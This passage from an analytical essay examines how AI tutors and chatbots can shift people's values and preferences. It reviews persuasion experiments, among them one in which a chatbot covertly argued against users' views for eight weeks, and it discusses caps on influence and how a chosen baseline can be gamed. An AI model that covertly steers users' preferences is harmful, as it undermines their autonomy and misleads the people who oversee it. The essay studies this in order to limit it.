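$$EU_\theta(\pi) \ge EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for all } \theta \in \Theta$$

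Here $EU_\theta(\pi)$ is the total rating that state of mind $\theta$ would expect to give policy $\pi$, and $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ is the policy of doing nothing. From the policies that pass, the software must also choose one that it can't improve for one state of mind without making it worse for another.

This test does allow some help. Suppose the software could offer Mira lessons in sound engineering, which she would rate at +3 a week while she wants music and +1 once she wants the technical trade. Both ratings are higher than those for being left alone, so the lessons pass. But because the test compares totals, it can also allow some steering. Over thirteen weeks, twelve weeks of sound engineering and one week of steering would total 26 by the ratings of the Mira who wants music, the same as leaving her alone. The software could therefore include a week she hates, as long as she rated the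 other weeks highly enough.

Carroll and colleagues assumed that the software knows all the ratings and how they change, but a real assistant would have to guess both from clicks and answers. They argue that this assumption strengthens their conclusion, because a person's different selves still disagree even when the software has perfect knowledge. That argument is right, but a model with invented numbers cannot show how much real assistants change people.

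### Experiments with brief conversations

Even a chatbot that recommends nothing can change what people report caring about, at least for a few minutes. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) asked 200 American adults to advise strangers on three real dilemmas. One came from an 18-year-old with a sports scholarship who wanted to become a personal trainer, while his stepfather wanted him to study law. After each dilemma, participants filled in a questionnaire about their own values. For the second dilemma, 150 participants first talked to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. The researchers instructed the chatbots to help people think, but not to recommend anything or argue for any value. The other 50 participants read a fixed AI-written text that restated the considerations in the dilemma.

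People who had talked to a chatbot moved towards personal interests and away from social ones by 0.31 to 0.43 points more than the readers did, on a scale based on ratings from 1 to 6. This difference is about a third to half of a standard deviation. Most of the change came from values such as achievement and power. All three chatbots moved people in much the same direction. People's opinions of the chatbot did not predict how far they moved.

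When the talkers handled the next dilemma without AI, they barely differed from the readers any more. The talkers had also spent nearly four minutes longer on the second task, so some of the effect could come from the extra time thinking about the dilemma. A shift this brief would matter most to a pupil who talks to a chatbot and submits her course choices straight afterwards.

*The AI's Poker Face* (2026) also found that spoken conversations with an AI changed people's opinions even when the AI wasn't instructed to persuade them. Among people who talked to the version with no assigned position, those who disagreed with it at the start changed their opinions more.

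A chatbot with a consistent point of view can have a longer effect. Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, tested 124 people three times on 20 moral dilemmas. They first answered alone. A week later, they discussed every dilemma with a chatbot before answering, using a version that reasoned either from moral rules or from consequences. Two weeks after that, they answered alone again.

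| Difference between the two groups | Right after the conversations | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Leaning towards rules | 0.90 standard deviations | 0.53 |
| Leaning towards good consequences | 0.98 standard deviations | 0.73 |

Each group had moved towards its own chatbot's principles, and more than half of the difference remained after two weeks. Lyu and colleagues take this as a sign that people had internalised the principles. But participants answered dilemmas they had already discussed, so some may have remembered the arguments. Memory is less likely to be the whole explanation because, in a second experiment, the shifts also affected how people judged social and political policies.

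Changes in political opinion last similarly. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports that 36% to 42% of the immediate effect of a persuasive conversation with GPT-4o remained a month later.

### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

The best evidence against the fear of slow, hidden influence is a field experiment, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026). The researchers randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot. The third also used an ordinary chatbot, then had one conversation in which an AI openly tried to persuade them.

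| Treatment | Change in attitude | Equivalent on a yes-or-no policy question |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert persuasion | 0.034 standard deviations | 1 percentage point |
| One openly persuasive conversation | 0.36 standard deviations | 21 percentage points |

The large effect of the open conversation fits the finding in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) that AI persuaded people better than champion debaters and professional canvassers did, mainly because it produced more information faster. The small effect of covert persuasion supports the claim in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) that the persuasive power AI shows in studies has not carried over to the outside world. One reason, according to Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, is that chatbots cannot force their users into openly persuasive conversations.

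A school can come much closer to doing so. The covert chatbot had to wait until users raised the subject, but a tutor chooses the subject of every lesson and the pupil has to attend. An adviser that openly tells a pupil why she should consider nursing also resembles the open conversation more than the covert one. The field experiment is therefore good evidence that occasional hidden remarks do little to change political views, but much weaker evidence about the effects of a compulsory tutor.

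The persuasion experiments also tested the effects of talk, whereas a tutor can change a pupil through practice. In *Recognising the importance of preference change*, Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) proposed a framework in which people's abilities, behaviour and surroundings all shape their preferences. On average, people come to prefer activities they find easier, which would help explain how practice in dosage arithmetic drew Hanna, the invented pupil, to nursing. She might have good reason to welcome that, since people choose careers partly by finding out what they are good at.

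None of these experiments followed career aspirations, and the longest lasted about two months. How a small weekly effect adds up over years depends on how much of it survives. If each lesson shifts a preference by one point and a share $r$ of the accumulated shift lasts until the following week, the total after $n$ lessons is

$$\frac{1 - r^n}{1 - r}$$

If nothing lasts, as in the values experiment, the total never exceeds one point. If 40% lasts a month, roughly as with the political conversations, then $r$ is about 0.8 and eighty weekly lessons add up to about 5 points. If 98% lasts from one week to the next, they add up to about 40. Real effects may vary in size from week to week and fade unevenly, but the calculation suggests that researchers who want to predict a tutor's effect should measure how long each change lasts at least as carefully as its initial size.

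### A cap on influence

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, object that a test like ParetoUD would often recommend doing nothing. They accept that AI systems will change people's preferences and propose a limit on how far. Their measure is the gap between the preferences a person would have on average under the AI system's policy $\pi$ and under a baseline policy $\pi_0$:

$$\Delta(t) = d\left(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\right)$$

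Here $d$ measures distance. The gap must stay below one limit at every moment, and its sum over time must stay below another. They suggest that the baseline in education could be a human tutor.

Suppose Mira's school measures her interest in music on a scale from 0 to 10 and limits the gap to 2 in any term and 5 in total.

| End of term | With a human tutor | With the AI tutor | Gap | Total so far |
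|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 8 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 7 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 7 | 4 | 3 | 6 |

The AI tutor breaks both limits in the fourth term. Some of the learner's loss of interest would have happened anyway, and the measure rightly leaves that out.

The cap works less well in other cases. Suppose a good AI tutor raises a pupil's interest in chemistry one point higher than a human tutor would have, and the difference lasts. That point counts again every term, so the tutor exceeds the total limit in the sixth term even though nothing else has changed. The formula also compares averages, so if a system were equally likely to raise or lower Mira's interest by three points, the expected gap would be zero. And because the cap limits only distance, it treats good and bad changes alike.

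Kanwal and Tran combine the cap with four other conditions. The first is that the person approves of the outcome at the end. A successfully steered Mira would approve, so this condition needs the cap beside it, for much the same reason that an adaptive preference is poor evidence that someone has enough. The second is that the system must not make the person's factual beliefs less accurate. This would rule out exaggerating the number of technical jobs but still allow an adviser to correct a pupil who believes that most biology graduates become doctors. The third is that the system must keep a person's options open when it is unsure what she wants. The fourth limits the conflict the system creates between her short-term wants and her deeper commitments.

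### Preferences about one's own change

A person can also have views about how her wants should change, and Franklin and colleagues distinguish two kinds. A meta-preference is about which preferences to have, as when someone wishes she enjoyed exercise. A preference-change preference is about how preferences change, such as whether a teacher or a hypnotist changes them.

These ideas would let software respect a learner's aspirations as well as her current tastes. Mira might allow her tutor to show her subjects she has never tried and correct her factual errors, but forbid it to praise her more warmly for technical work than for music. Her school could check for uneven praise by comparing the tutor's comments on technical and musical work of similar quality. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model cannot represent such wishes directly, because it rates the software's actions and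 not changes from one state of mind to another.

Franklin and colleagues cite a draft of the European Union's AI Act that banned harmful subliminal techniques, and an argument that such techniques violate autonomy because people cannot correctly understand why they have the resulting preferences. A pupil sees every exercise an AI tutor gives her, so the tutoring is not subliminal. But if she doesn't know how the software chooses the exercises, she may believe that she discovered a natural talent for technical work when the software gave her an extra year of practice at it.

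A fourteen-year-old may have no settled preferences about how she develops, and the software can influence those preferences too. If Mira writes her conditions after a year with the tutor, they may already reflect its lessons. She could write them before she starts and revise them each year with an adult who has no stake in her choice. Franklin and colleagues also warn that a weak meta-preference should not automatically override a strong ordinary one. If Mira once said she would like to become more practical, that would not justify taking away the music she loves.

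### Who sets the baseline

Kanwal and Tran leave the choice of baseline open, and that choice can decide whether an AI tutor passes. The AI tutor in the example left Mira's interest in music at 4, and a human tutor would have left it at 7, so the gap was 3. But if the school had already cut its music department, and her interest would have fallen to 4 even without the AI tutor, the gap in the fourth term would be zero. A ministry that wanted more technicians could make its software look harmless by first removing the alternatives.

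A human tutor is not a neutral standard either. A tutor who used to be an engineer may encourage engineering, and a school's tutors may together discourage girls from it. If the average local tutor is the baseline, software that copied this bias would pass, but it could exceed its limit by giving girls more encouragement. Kanwal and Tran accept that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate when people's existing course reflects discrimination.

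Nobody can observe what Mira would have wanted with a different tutor. A school can only estimate it from similar pupils, ideally by randomly assigning some of them to human tutors and asking all of them each term what they hope to do. The supplier would have the most data, but also the most to gain from a lenient baseline, particularly if its fee depended on placements. An education authority may have its own quota of technicians to fill. A body independent of both could set the baseline and the limits before the software reaches the classroom, and include pupils and parents in the decision. Pupils and parents may well disagree about how much influence is too much. A family that runs a workshop might be delighted to see Mira's interest in music fall to 4, and by then Mira might agree with them.
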